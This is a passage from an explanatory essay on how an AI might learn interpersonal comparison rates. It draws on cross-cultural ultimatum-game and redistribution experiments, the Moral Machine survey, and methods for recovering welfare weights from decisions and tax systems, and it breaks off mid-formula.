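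An offer is also a poor measure of what the proposer thinks fair because, as Henrich and colleagues point out, it reflects both the proposer's social motives and a guess about what the responder will refuse. They therefore also ran a dictator game, in which the second player has no say, and average offers still ranged from 26 to 47 per cent. But other motives remain. Ainslie (2005), commenting on the first round of experiments, argued that no bargaining game can remove the pleasure of feeling generous, or people's concern about what they might infer about their own character from a choice.

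In 2013 the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace reported that ultimatum game offers varied widely within a single ethnic group, the Pahari Korwa. Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness* describes the group as a relatively isolated people in central India who still depend on hunting and gathering. According to The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014), some villages offered around 30 per cent and others as much as 70, a wider range than Henrich and colleagues found between their 15 populations. Some of that spread may be chance, since a single village supplies few players. Lamba and Mace argued that fairness might not be a cultural norm, or at least not one that a whole ethnic group shares.

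The Pahari Korwa responders refused only five offers, so fear of refusal gave proposers little reason to offer half. This is hard to reconcile with Binmore's view that a fairness norm is a way of choosing among equilibria. In an equilibrium of this game, the proposer offers exactly the least that the responder will accept. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* notes that studies across societies have consistently failed to find people using such strategies. Binmore could reply that people bring habits from repeated dealings to a game they play once. The results would then be consistent with his theory, but an AI trained on such games would be learning about dealings that the experimenters never observed.

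People may even follow a division they would prefer to change. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition, not by social policing* examines rice-growing households in China whose convention is to share a joint harvest equally, whatever labour each put in. In an ultimatum game over 50 jin of rice (a jin is half a kilogram), proposers whose household had done twice the work preferred a split by labour and expected most others to prefer it too. Of the 20 responders, 19 would have accepted 17 jin, about their share under a split by labour, and 19 would have accepted an equal share of 25. An AI that inferred values only from how these households divide harvests would wrongly conclude that they give labour no weight.

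### Luck and merit in 60 countries

Researchers can remove self-interest by asking people to decide about others. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) did this with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, whom the polling company Gallup interviewed in 2018. Each respondent decided how to divide money between two real workers recruited online, one of whom had earned $6 and the other nothing. The respondent could leave the money alone, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3, with amounts adjusted for local prices.

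The researchers randomly varied what respondents heard. In the luck condition, a lottery had decided who earned the $6. In the merit condition, the more productive worker had earned it. A third condition repeated the lottery, but half of any money that the respondent moved would disappear, so equalising left the workers with $2 each.

The researchers scored each decision by dividing the difference between the two workers' pay by their total pay, so leaving the money alone scores 1 and equalising it scores 0. In a 2020 presentation, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues reported that basing the initial pay on merit instead of luck raised the average score by 0.26, whereas adding a cost to redistribution raised it by only 0.05.

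Countries differed most over luck. When a lottery decided who got the money, Norwegians left the least inequality in place and Chinese respondents left the most. Learning that the winner had earned the money changed people's decisions least in India and China and most in Canada and Australia. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press summary of the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, adds that majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck.

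From these choices the researchers estimate what share of people in each country holds each of three views. Egalitarians reject both kinds of inequality, libertarians accept both, and meritocrats accept only inequality from merit. Because each respondent saw only one condition, the researchers get these shares by subtraction. If 30 per cent of a country's respondents accept inequality from luck and 70 per cent accept it from merit, they count 30 per cent as libertarians, 40 per cent as meritocrats and the remaining 30 per cent as egalitarians. This method doesn't identify which view any particular person holds, so an AI could not use it to infer a user's view from their nationality.

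The three categories are also fairly coarse. In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) find that most respondents hold intermediate positions and that high stakes hardly change their answers. People also distinguish between kinds of luck. In experiments in the United States, France and China, Yusof and Sartor made some workers earn more because they happened to meet buyers who needed their skills. Americans accepted this inequality more readily than inequality from pure chance, although neither depended on effort. The French and Chinese results pointed the same way.

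The small effect of cost may be the most useful result for an AI learning comparison rates. Without the cost, equalising takes $3 from one worker and gives $3 to the other. With the cost, it takes $4 and gives $2. A respondent maximising a weighted sum of the workers' money would equalise in the second case only if the poorer worker's dollars counted at least twice as much. A respondent who wanted equal gains would ignore the cost. The small effect therefore fits Binmore's proportional rule better than the weighted utilitarian one. But it doesn't rule out the utilitarian one, because a utilitarian who thinks a person's first few dollars matter far more than the next few would also equalise in both cases.

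The difference between Norway and China is harder to interpret. Suppose people in both countries follow the proportional rule with equal indices. If Norwegians measure gains from before the lottery, when neither worker had anything, they will want each worker to get $3. If Chinese respondents measure gains from after the lottery, when one worker already has $6, they will see nothing left to share and leave the money alone. The two countries would then have the same comparison rate but different ideas of the status quo. The experiment doesn't test this explanation against the others. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, mentions another possibility in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, which is that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck because everything that happens has a meaning.

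### Whose life a car should spare

*The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, comes closest to a direct survey of how people weigh one person against another. Visitors to a website decided whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

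Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes most of Latin America. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality also distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status victims.

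The published results measure how much a feature changes a victim's chance of being spared, not an exchange rate. Suppose that 75 per cent of visitors would save one child over one elderly person. Someone who values the child's life at 1.01 times the elderly person's gives the same answer as someone who values it at ten times, so the percentage shows little about how strongly visitors favour the child. To find a rate, we would have to add elderly people to the other side until the visitor was indifferent, and even then it would be a rate between lives. A preference for saving the young could simply reflect the years they have left.

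Critics have also questioned the sample and the dilemmas. The visitors chose to take part and needed internet access, and young, educated men were overrepresented, so the sample does not represent the populations of the countries compared. The dilemmas assume that the car knows exactly who will die, which a real car would not. They also force people to favor one side. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally, and most did so when the sides differed in sex, age or status. Many people may therefore think these features should have no weight, an answer the original format did not allow.

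### Several explanations for one division

Together, the three projects provide an AI with many observations of who gets what, but the same observation can result from different comparison rates, rules, beliefs or circumstances. For example, if a community divides $6 by giving Ann $4 and Ben $2, there are at least four possible explanations.

| What favours Ann | How it leads to $4 and $2 | Prediction for $12 |
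|---|---|---|
| The comparison rate | Ann's index is 2 and Ben's is 1 | $8 and $4 |
| The status quo | Indices are equal, but people think $2 was already Ann's | $7 and $5 |
| Beliefs about desert | Pay per hour is equal, and people believe Ann worked twice as long | $6 and $6 if they learn that both worked equally |
| Local conditions | People think an even split fair, but Ann would refuse less than two-thirds | $6 and $6 if Ann cannot refuse |

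The last column gives possible ways to tell them apart, which requires changing one condition at a time. The ultimatum experiments alone cannot distinguish all four, although adding the dictator game helps with the fourth. Almås and colleagues control beliefs about desert by telling respondents why one worker earned more, and they remove the threat of refusal, but every respondent starts with the same split of $6 for one worker and nothing for the other. The Moral Machine holds most circumstances fixed, and visitors supply their own reasons for caring about age or status.

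Experience can also change a person's fairness judgments without any change in culture. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people who had lost a tournament later redistributed more to others who lost in similar situations. It also describes a randomised trial in the United States in which children who attended pre-school became more egalitarian than a control group. In Norway, most fifth-grade pupils are egalitarians, but from the seventh grade the most common view is meritocratic. An AI comparing a country with many young users to one with older users could mistake an age difference for a cultural one.

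### Schulz's argument about utility scales

The experiments measure gains in money or lives. The philosopher Armin Schulz asks whether people in different cultures want things with the same intensity. He uses "utility" to mean how strongly a person values something, not only a summary of the person's choices, so two people could make the same choices while one cares far more about the outcome.

Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, is unconvinced by the idea that humans, being one species, should have evolved similar utility scales, as they have similar livers. Similarity within a species may not be close enough for comparison. Sugar maple leaves, for example, are typically about 4.5 inches across, but one leaf can be twice as wide as another. People also learn from their culture how to value things. Stoic lectures recommend restraint, while in the biblical story Jacob tears his clothes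 in grief and refuses to be comforted. Schulz argues that such teaching can give people a baseline and a sense of how large a reaction is appropriate, which are the zero and the unit of a utility scale that choices don't determine.

He also needs to explain why a society would settle on one scale if the scale makes no difference to how well anyone does. He answers that scales spread along with practices that do make a difference, because people learn both from the same stories. In his simulation, ten families settle an area, and each gets a random farming method and a random utility scale, both numbered up to 100. One farming method is best, but nobody knows which. The family whose method is closest to the best one determines the society's founding myth, through which people learn both that family's method and its scale.

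Families with better farming methods are more likely to reproduce. Children start with their parents' method and scale, with small random changes, and then move towards the myth. For the scale, the rule is

new scale = old scale + d(1 − b) × (myth's scale − old scale)

Here b measures how attached people are to their own habits, and d measures how closely they learn the scale along with the farming. Suppose a child starts at 40, the myth's value is 75, and b is 0.5. If d is 1, the child moves to 57.5, and the next generation starts near there. If d is 0.2, the child moves only to 43.5. The myth's scale stays where the founders set it even as its farming advice improves over the generations.

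One run ended with scales between 70 and 80 and another with scales between 25 and 35, so the two societies had no scale in common. They differed only because, by chance, their founding myths contained different scales. Within a society, scales usually stayed close together even when d was small, although the spread eventually became substantial.

The simulation assumes that everyone moves towards one myth, which makes convergence almost inevitable, so it shows a possible process but is not evidence that the process happened. Testing it would be difficult, since Schulz assumes that scales cannot be detected from ordinary behaviour. He also admits that people may learn from their culture only how to express their feelings, not how strongly to feel them. Still, his argument gives some reason to expect neighbours to have similar scales, and it weakens the reason for expecting the same of people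 from different cultures.

### Why local rates do not connect two cultures

An AI could know the exact rates within two societies and still not know the rate between them. Suppose it learns that in Ann's society one unit of Ann's utility counts as two of her neighbour Alma's, and that in Ben's society one unit of Ben's counts as three of his neighbour Bo's. Multiplying every utility number in Ben's society by ten would not change the ratio of three or anyone's choices, but it would change the rate between Ben and Ann by a factor of ten. The AI has learned nothing that favours one of these rates over the other. To link 60 societies, it would need 59 such rates, one for each society after the first.

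None of the three projects tested how people weigh a member of their own society against a foreigner. In Henrich and colleagues' experiments, players divided money within their own populations. The Moral Machine didn't specify its victims' nationalities, and *Fairness Across the World* had respondents everywhere judge workers from the same online pool.

People do make such comparisons, but people from different societies can disagree about the rates. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022) asked 64,000 people in 60 countries to split hypothetical money, and found large differences within and between countries in how far people treat outsiders like members of their own groups. Suppose that Ann's society and Ben's each count a dollar for an outsider as half a dollar for one of their own. A dollar for Ben is then worth 50 cents for Ann by her society's norm, but $2 for Ann by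 his. The rates differ by a factor of four even though both societies favor their own members to the same degree.

Schulz is more hopeful, suggesting that studying a culture's writing, myths and art could help work out how to convert its utility scale into another's. This might narrow the range of plausible rates. But a text records how people describe their feelings, and Schulz himself cautions that cultures may express feelings differently without differing in how strongly they feel them.

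### One average, local rates or a rate for each context

To compare the options open to a global AI, suppose that Ann and Ben live in different societies and share 60 hours a month on a powerful computer. Ann started the project and Ben joined later. Ann's society thinks a founder should get twice as much as a newcomer, whereas Ben's thinks partners should share equally. Suppose also that each hour is as useful to its user as the one before, and that the AI follows the proportional rule and measures each person's gain in hours, starting from zero.

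| Method | Ann's hours | Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of Ann's society | 40 | 20 |
| Norm of Ben's society | 30 | 30 |
| Average of the Ann-to-Ben ratios (1.5) | 36 | 24 |
| Average of the Ben-to-Ann ratios (0.75) | 34.3 | 25.7 |

If the AI used one average rate, it would apply the same standard to every pair of users. But the average depends on which way round the designer writes the ratio, as the last two rows show. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root avoids this problem and gives Ann 35.1 hours, but the designer must still decide how much weight to give each society. If nine-tenths of the AI's users come from Ben's society and the AI weights the average accordingly, Ann gets only 31 hours. Neither split matches either society's own norm. Noothigattu and colleagues took a similar approach to the Moral Machine data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*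 (2018). They fitted a model of each of 1.3 million voters and averaged the models, so the countries with the most voters had the most influence.

Local rates respect a society's norm when everyone involved shares it. They fail for Ann and Ben, because giving each the share their own society recommends would take 70 hours. The AI could apply the norm of the computer's location, as drivers follow the rules of the country they are in. That would settle the dispute, but it would also let whoever decides where to put the computer choose the comparison rate.

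The AI would learn a rate for each context from people who already share computers across the two societies. If such partners have settled on 35 hours for founders and 25 for newcomers, their practice is evidence about the comparison the AI has to make. Communities of newcomers may also develop their own fairness norms. *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* reanalyses games with 234 people from traditional villages and from villages created by a land reform in the 1980s. According to its title, play was fairer after resettlement.

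The drawback is that each context needs its own evidence. Sixty countries form 1,770 pairs, and many pairs will have no history of sharing anything like a computer. Small changes in context also matter. In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) had 316 pairs of villagers in Sierra Leone play the ultimatum game and found that average offers rose when the proposer knew who the receiver was. An AI that learned from anonymous users could therefore be wrong about partners who know each other. Somebody also has to decide which context a case belongs to. Ann would prefer the AI to classify hers and Ben's as a business with a founder, while Ben would prefer a partnership.

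Local rates are the natural choice when everyone affected belongs to one community with a settled norm, and a context rate is better for mixed groups with an established practice. An average is easy to compute in every case, but it doesn't describe a norm that Ann and Ben share. The Nash bargaining solution isn't neutral either, since it would give Ann 40 hours if she could get 20 by leaving the partnership. Where no shared practice exists, the AI's designers have to choose the rate themselves, and they should tell Ann and Ben that they did.

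## Recovering weights from a decision-maker's choices

When the people an AI serves share no practice for dividing something, its designers need another source for the comparison rate. They could look to a person or office that already decides for many people, such as a health department or a food charity. If that decision-maker has weighed people's interests consistently, an AI might work out the weights from its past decisions.

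*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) treats recovering these weights as a statistical problem. Its motivating example is the thousands of decisions that US public health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools protected medically vulnerable people but was very hard on students and parents. If the officials were trying to serve the public, they presumably had some measure of public welfare in mind. Recovering that measure would help outsiders understand the officials' priorities and let a machine imitate their decisions in new cases.

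### The power mean

A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number for the group. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the decision-maker uses a weighted power mean:

W = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + wₙuₙᵖ)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, which must be positive, and wᵢ is that person's welfare weight. The weights add to 1. The exponent p determines how much the decision-maker minds inequality. At p = 1 the formula is the weighted utilitarian rule. As p falls, low utilities matter more, and at minus infinity only the worst-off person counts. At p = 0 the formula becomes a weighted version of the Nash product, in which each utility is raised to the power of its weight. Values of p above 1 favour whoever is already doing best. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family to evaluate voting rules. It calls the extreme case "maximax" and includes it mainly for completeness,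 since maximax largely represents unfairness.

Suppose that plan X gives Ann 9 and Ben 1, plan Y gives them 4 each, and their weights are equal.

| p | Welfare of plan X | Welfare of plan Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | X |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Y |
| −1 | 1.8 | 4 | Y |
| −∞ | 1 | 4 | Y |

Unless p is 1, the comparison rate depends on how much Ann and Ben each have, as well as on their weights. For small changes, one unit for Ben counts as (w_Ben/w_Ann) × (u_Ann/u_Ben)^(1−p) units for Ann. With equal weights and p = 0.5, one unit for Ben counts as 3 units for Ann at plan X, where Ann has nine times as much as Ben, and as 1 unit at plan Y, where they have the same amount. An AI therefore has to learn both p and the weights.

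### How many decisions are enough

Pardeshi and colleagues study two learning tasks. In one, the learner receives each policy's utilities for everyone and the decision-maker's numerical score for the policy. In the other, it receives pairs of policies and which one the decision-maker preferred. Comparisons are closer to what real records contain, because officials make choices but rarely publish welfare scores.

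If the learner already knows the weights, it can work out p from one exact score, because W rises with p whenever people's utilities differ. Suppose a policy gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben a utility of 4, and their weights are equal. A score of 2.5 implies p = 1, a score of 2 implies p = 0, and a score of 1.6 implies p = −1. A comparison reveals less, since choosing plan Y over plan X shows only that p is below 0.5.

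If the weights are known, the number of scores needed for a given accuracy does not depend on n, the size of the group, and the number of comparisons needed grows with log n. If the weights are unknown, both grow with n log n. Going from 18 people to 1,000 would roughly double the comparisons needed with known weights, but multiply them by about 130 with unknown weights. In practice, weights are usually "known" because somebody has decided to count everyone equally. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) points out that choosing equal weights also expresses a view about how to distribute value.

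These results describe how the problem grows, but their guarantees are loose. For 18 people with unknown weights, the formula for comparisons guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best achievable only after roughly 300 million comparisons. The formula covers the worst case, so an ordinary problem may need far fewer. The guarantee is also only about predicting the decision-maker's choices. A learner can predict these well with the wrong p and weights if the record lacks cases that would expose the mistake. The mistake becomes a problem when an AI applies what it learned from decisions about school closures to decisions about hospital beds.

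Noise raises the requirement. If a fixed share ρ of the comparisons is wrong, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10 per cent and 25 times as many at 40 per cent. In a more realistic model, mistakes are more common when two policies are close in welfare:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ(log W(A) − log W(B))))

A decision-maker with τ = 0 chooses at random. One with τ = 1 has a two-in-three chance of choosing a policy that produces twice the welfare of its rival. The learner can estimate τ along with p and the weights.

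For their experiments, Pardeshi and colleagues used utility functions that an earlier project had fitted to 18 people involved with a US food charity. They simulated the decision-maker by picking random weights, setting p to 2.72 for the scores and −1.62 for the comparisons, and adding noise. They then tested whether their algorithm, which tries many values of p and adjusts the weights for each, could recover the weights and p. With more data and less noise, the estimated weights moved closer to the true ones. Estimates of p varied more in the comparison experiment, possibly because changing a negative p has less effect on how well the model fits. The experiments show that the algorithm can estimate the weights and p of a decision-maker who decides as the model assumes, but they give no evidence that the charity's staff, or anyone else, decides this way.

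A learner that can choose its questions does not have to wait for informative cases to turn up, but it still has to ask a minimum number of questions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* derives this minimum for a simpler problem, learning how much someone cares about each of d features of an outcome. In the worst case, the minimum number of comparisons is proportional to d log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, so ten times as many features require at least about ten times as many questions.

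### Why choices do not reveal the unit

Pardeshi and colleagues take everyone's utilities as given. They acknowledge that real estimates contain errors, but the unit would remain a problem even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose we multiply person i's utilities by a positive number cᵢ and multiply that person's weight by cᵢ^(−p). Then

(wᵢcᵢ^(−p)) × (cᵢuᵢ)ᵖ = wᵢuᵢᵖ

Every term in the sum stays the same, so the ranking of policies does too. Rescaling the new weights to add up to 1 multiplies W by the same constant for every policy, which changes no choice. The decision-maker's choices therefore identify the weights only relative to a chosen utility scale for each person. The next table starts with equal weights, doubles all of Ben's utility numbers, and shows the weights that would reproduce the same choices.

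| p | Ben's weight divided by Ann's |
|---|---|
| 2.72 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 |
| −1.62 | 3.1 |

Numerical scores would avoid the problem by revealing the constant, but only if the decision-maker states them on the same scale as the individual utilities, so that a policy giving everyone 4 scores 4. A decision-maker who can do that already has a common scale.

The ambiguity is harmless if an AI imitates the same decision-maker using the same utility numbers, because any mistake in the units cancels out. It matters when someone takes the weights to show whom the decision-maker favours, or combines them with utilities from another source. For example, a designer who replaces the software that estimates users' utilities but keeps the old weights may change every comparison rate without noticing.

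At p = 0 the choice of unit doesn't matter, because cᵢ⁰ is always 1. If Ann's weight is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.4, a 1 per cent loss for Ann balances a 1.5 per cent gain for Ben, whatever units we use. We can therefore identify the weights from the choices without a common unit, but we can't use them to work out how many of Ben's units equal one of Ann's. In bargaining theory, these weights represent bargaining strength. If Ann and Ben were dividing $100 and each valued every dollar equally, Ann would get $60.

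Percentages still depend on where zero is. In the earlier example, the unweighted Nash product favours plan Y by 16 to 9. Adding 10 to Ben's utility under both plans does not change his choices, but plan X then wins by 99 to 56. In general, changing the weights cannot undo a change of zero. The whole power-mean family therefore needs what *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) describes as a common ratio scale, on which everyone's zero is fixed and the only permitted change is to multiply all utilities by the same number.

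Binmore's social indices can also be written as weights in this family. A social index divides a person's utility, so an index of s becomes a weight of s^(−p). If Adam's index is 1.5 and Eve's is 1, Adam's weight relative to Eve's is 0.67 at p = 1, 1.5 at p = −1 and about 58 at p = −10. A higher index lowers a person's weight when p is positive and raises it when p is negative, which is why the same index favoured opposite people under the two rules in the Meeting Game. At p = −∞ the weights have no effect on the power mean, so it can represent Binmore's proportional rule only if somebody has already divided each person's gain by the right index, which is the number the AI was supposed to learn.

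In more recent work, the designer chooses the unit for comparing people. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh, 2026) considers stakeholders who say only whether a proposed lottery over options is acceptable. When no lottery satisfies everyone, the algorithm minimises a power mean of people's shortfalls, the amounts by which a lottery falls short of what each person would accept. In one version, the number of questions needed does not grow with the number of stakeholders. But Teh says that yes-or-no answers do not reveal how to compare one person's shortfall with another's, and therefore measures shortfalls with a normalised distance.

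### Measuring the benefits first

The alternative to assuming a scale is to measure what people gain. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022; revised in 2025 as *What Do Policies Value?*) did this for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families if their children attended school and the family visited a doctor regularly. A poverty score determined which households had priority. Such a score may favour a group because its members' gains count for more, or only because they gain more.

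Mexico's government had introduced the programme to villages in random order, 320 in 1998 and 186 in 2000, so Björkegren and colleagues could estimate how much different kinds of household gained in consumption, child health and schooling. They then looked for welfare weights that would produce the programme's ranking. The score ranked indigenous households 47 per cent higher than similar non-indigenous households. But indigenous households gained so much more from the money that the ranking implied a weight 11.7 per cent lower for them.

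That figure depends on the chosen unit, the logarithm of consumption, which treats a 10 per cent rise as equally valuable to a rich household and a poor one. In this unit, a household's weight falls by 0.14 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. If consumption rises in line with income, the weight on an extra peso falls by about 1.14 per cent for the same rise in income. The same policy would therefore seem nearly indifferent to income to someone who saw only the first number, but strongly in favour of the poor to someone who saw only the second.

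It is also doubtful that the lower weight for indigenous households reflected anyone's view of how much their gains should count. Officials designed the score to identify poor households from characteristics such as housing and occupation, and began using it before the trial had measured what anyone gained. Björkegren and colleagues say only that the weights are consistent with the policy, and that policymakers may have had mistaken beliefs about its effects. Under a new score that the government adopted in 2003, the estimated weight for indigenous households was 1.5 per cent higher than for others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that copied the weights from the original score would have discounted these households' gains because of a side effect of how officials tried to identify the poor.

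### Dislike of inequality or a lower weight for one person

Even with a perfect common scale, different rules can lead to the same choice. A decision-maker who picks plan Y, with 4 each, over plan X, with 9 for Ann and 1 for Ben, may weight them equally and have a p below 0.5, or may be a utilitarian who gives Ann a weight below ⅜. We can tell these apart by replacing X with a plan that gives Ann 1 and Ben 9. The decision-maker who dislikes inequality still prefers 4 each, whereas the utilitarian takes the unequal plan. If Ann is the richer person in every recorded decision, the record contains no such swap, and more data of the same kind would not help.

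The exponent p is also ambiguous, because squaring everyone's utilities and halving p leaves every choice unchanged, since (u²)^(p/2) = uᵖ. Deriving utilities from choices between gambles rules this out, because squaring them would misrepresent those choices. But analysts often use dollars or days of waiting instead of utility. The estimated p then reflects both the decision-maker's dislike of inequality and people's tendency to value an extra dollar less the more money they have.

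Experimenters can isolate the rule by making the recipients interchangeable, so that nobody has a reason to weight them differently. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked people in the United States to imagine a hotel manager choosing one drink for two guests. For each of 20 choices, participants saw numbers for how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the drinks were worth 3 and 4 to the two guests (the most equal), 5 and 8 (the best for the worse-off guest), 4 and 11 (the largest total), and 2 and 12 (the most for either guest).

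In the basic version, which had 36 participants, helping the worse-off guest best described the choices of 83 per cent, and maximising the total best described those of 3 per cent. When the manager was a robot, the shares were 63 and 17 per cent. When participants were one of the guests but did not know which, the shares were 48 and 18 per cent, and another 27 per cent went for the highest single score. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy". Differences between the versions were not statistically significant overall, so the study gives little reason to think people want a robot to follow a different rule.

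Gates and colleagues also had some participants choose two or three drinks in a row for the same guests. These participants tended to even out the guests' totals over the series. Among those choosing two drinks, 87 per cent showed concern for the worse-off guest when the researchers analysed the totals, but only 58 per cent did on the first drink and 46 per cent on the second. An AI that treated each decision separately would underestimate how much these people cared about the worse-off guest.

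The label "worst-off" may be too strict for what participants did. Drinks that were best for the worse-off guest also tended to be the most equal. In the example, every power mean with equal weights and p below about −0.5 ranks the second drink above the third, so a milder dislike of inequality would produce the same choice. The Nash product, which Gates and colleagues did not test, ranks the third drink above the second, by 44 to 40.

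*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) did test it. The researchers asked Americans which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits, in amounts of 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product of the benefits give different answers in only 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, so the researchers concentrated on these. In one, a proposal saves two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has a much larger product.

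When participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 responses agreed with the Nash product, 37 agreed with the sum, and 63 chose a proposal that neither rule recommended. With charts, between 145 and 165 agreed with the product and between 24 and 38 with the sum. The charts probably helped people understand the task, because people also did much better with charts when both rules recommended the same proposal. Moore and colleagues report that people also preferred the product to a rule that favors the worst-off group and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty.

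In both studies, people did not simply add up the numbers they saw, but the findings differ on the rule for the worst-off. It is hard to say why, because the studies also differ in the number of recipients, the size of the gaps and the question asked. Moore and colleagues cite other experiments, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which participants preferred the larger total to the highest minimum.

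A preference for the Nash product doesn't show that people reject utilitarianism. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so a utilitarian who thinks each extra dollar benefits a person less than the last could make the same choices. The result also depends on people measuring gains from roughly zero. If every group already had a saving of $100 and people counted it, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million.

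One response is to test many utility functions against the same choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares 526 functions for how people divide money between themselves and someone else, with randomly generated payoffs. These include envy, guilt, reference points and concern for whoever gets least. According to the paper, if the assumed function conflates several motives, a model that learns with it will conflate them too. This risk applies to Pardeshi and colleagues' algorithm whenever a decision-maker cares about something the power mean leaves out, such as who worked harder.

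### Learning the principles behind the weights

An AI that has learned weights only for particular people still needs a way to weight someone new. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children solve this problem by learning why people value each other. In their model, a person's choices depend on their own welfare plus a weighted sum of other people's. The weight on another person comes from the principles that apply to the relationship, such as kinship, shared group membership, friendship, belonging to a wider cooperative community, and a general concern for everyone. Specific feelings, such as love or hatred, can raise or lower this weight.

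Suppose Ann puts 0.3 on herself, 0.4 on kin, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on all people. Her sister, who also belongs to her group, gets 0.7. A stranger from the group gets 0.3 and an outsider gets 0.1. If Ann has a second sister, the learner can predict a weight of 0.7 without having seen Ann do anything for her.

The learner uses Bayesian inference to work out principles from choices, updating the probability of each explanation as evidence arrives. The inference is hierarchical, meaning the learner estimates each person's weights and their group's average weights together. A few observations of one member then help it predict the others.

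Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the method on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner mostly saw its own family and group. It quickly learned their principles, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. It was also slower to identify friendships than membership in the cooperative community. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies a similar hierarchical model to the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas, estimating each respondent's principles and their group's norms.

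This approach fits Binmore's claim that people acquire their indices from their culture, and it would let an AI learn from much less data. But when the learner has little data about someone, it treats that person as typical of their group. An AI with few users from a minority would therefore attribute roughly the same principles to each of them.

The model also settles both ambiguities by assuming that people add up welfare, so p is 1, and that the learner knows everyone's welfare on one scale. If that scale is wrong, the learner can mistake the error for prejudice. Suppose Ann values everyone equally, but an AI estimates outsiders' gains at twice their true size. When Ann treats a gain to an outsider as equal to the same gain to a neighbour, the AI will infer that she gives outsiders half weight. It will then conclude that she has an in-group principle as strong as her concern for all people,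 and apply that principle to outsiders she has never met.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues distinguish inferring other people's weights from adopting them. Their learner sets its own weights by moving them towards those of the people it values and adjusting them to fit its attachments. An AI's designers would have to decide whether it should set its weights in either of these ways.

### Data that would separate the explanations

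Besides swapping roles, an experimenter could change the status quo while keeping the options the same. This would matter to someone following the Nash or proportional rule but not to a utilitarian. Both tests are easier to set up in an experiment than to find in records of past decisions.

Setting the unit requires evidence from outside the decisions. A designer could measure benefits, as Björkegren and colleagues did, and get the parties to accept a common unit. Alternatively, the designer could ask the decision-maker separately how much Ann and Ben would each gain and which of them should have priority. The answers about gains would provide the decision-maker's own scale. But someone who cares little about Ben may express this by doubting that he would gain much, which would put the bias in the scale instead of the weights.

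Developers who train an AI on ratings from many users also need more answers from each user. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares a response worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but an egalitarian prefers the first. The survey reports that with only one comparison per rater, no method can determine which response the egalitarian should choose. Under certain assumptions about how raters differ, it is enough for each rater to make two comparisons or to pick the best of three responses.

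These assumptions can introduce their own unit for measuring preference strength. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for such ratings, treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. If Ann picks response A nine times in ten and Ben picks response B six times in ten, the model estimates that Ann's preference is more than five times as strong as Ben's. But Ben may care just as much as Ann and read the responses less carefully.

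## Weights implied by taxes and written into public cost-benefit rules

Governments compare people whenever they set taxes, because someone has to pay for every tax cut someone else gets. Economists have worked out the rates of comparison that tax systems imply, and some governments have written rates into their rules for judging public projects. Both kinds of rate are welfare weights on money, which measure how much an extra dollar counts when it goes to someone with a particular income. An AI designer can therefore compare the weights implied by a government's taxes with the weights it states in its rules.

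### Working backwards from a tax system

Economists usually start with welfare weights and a model of how people respond to taxes, then calculate the best tax system. The inverse-optimum method instead assumes that the existing tax system is the one the government wants, and solves for the weights that would make it the best available.

The method depends on what it costs the government to make people at a given income better off by $1. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, writes this cost as

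g(y) = 1 + FE(y)

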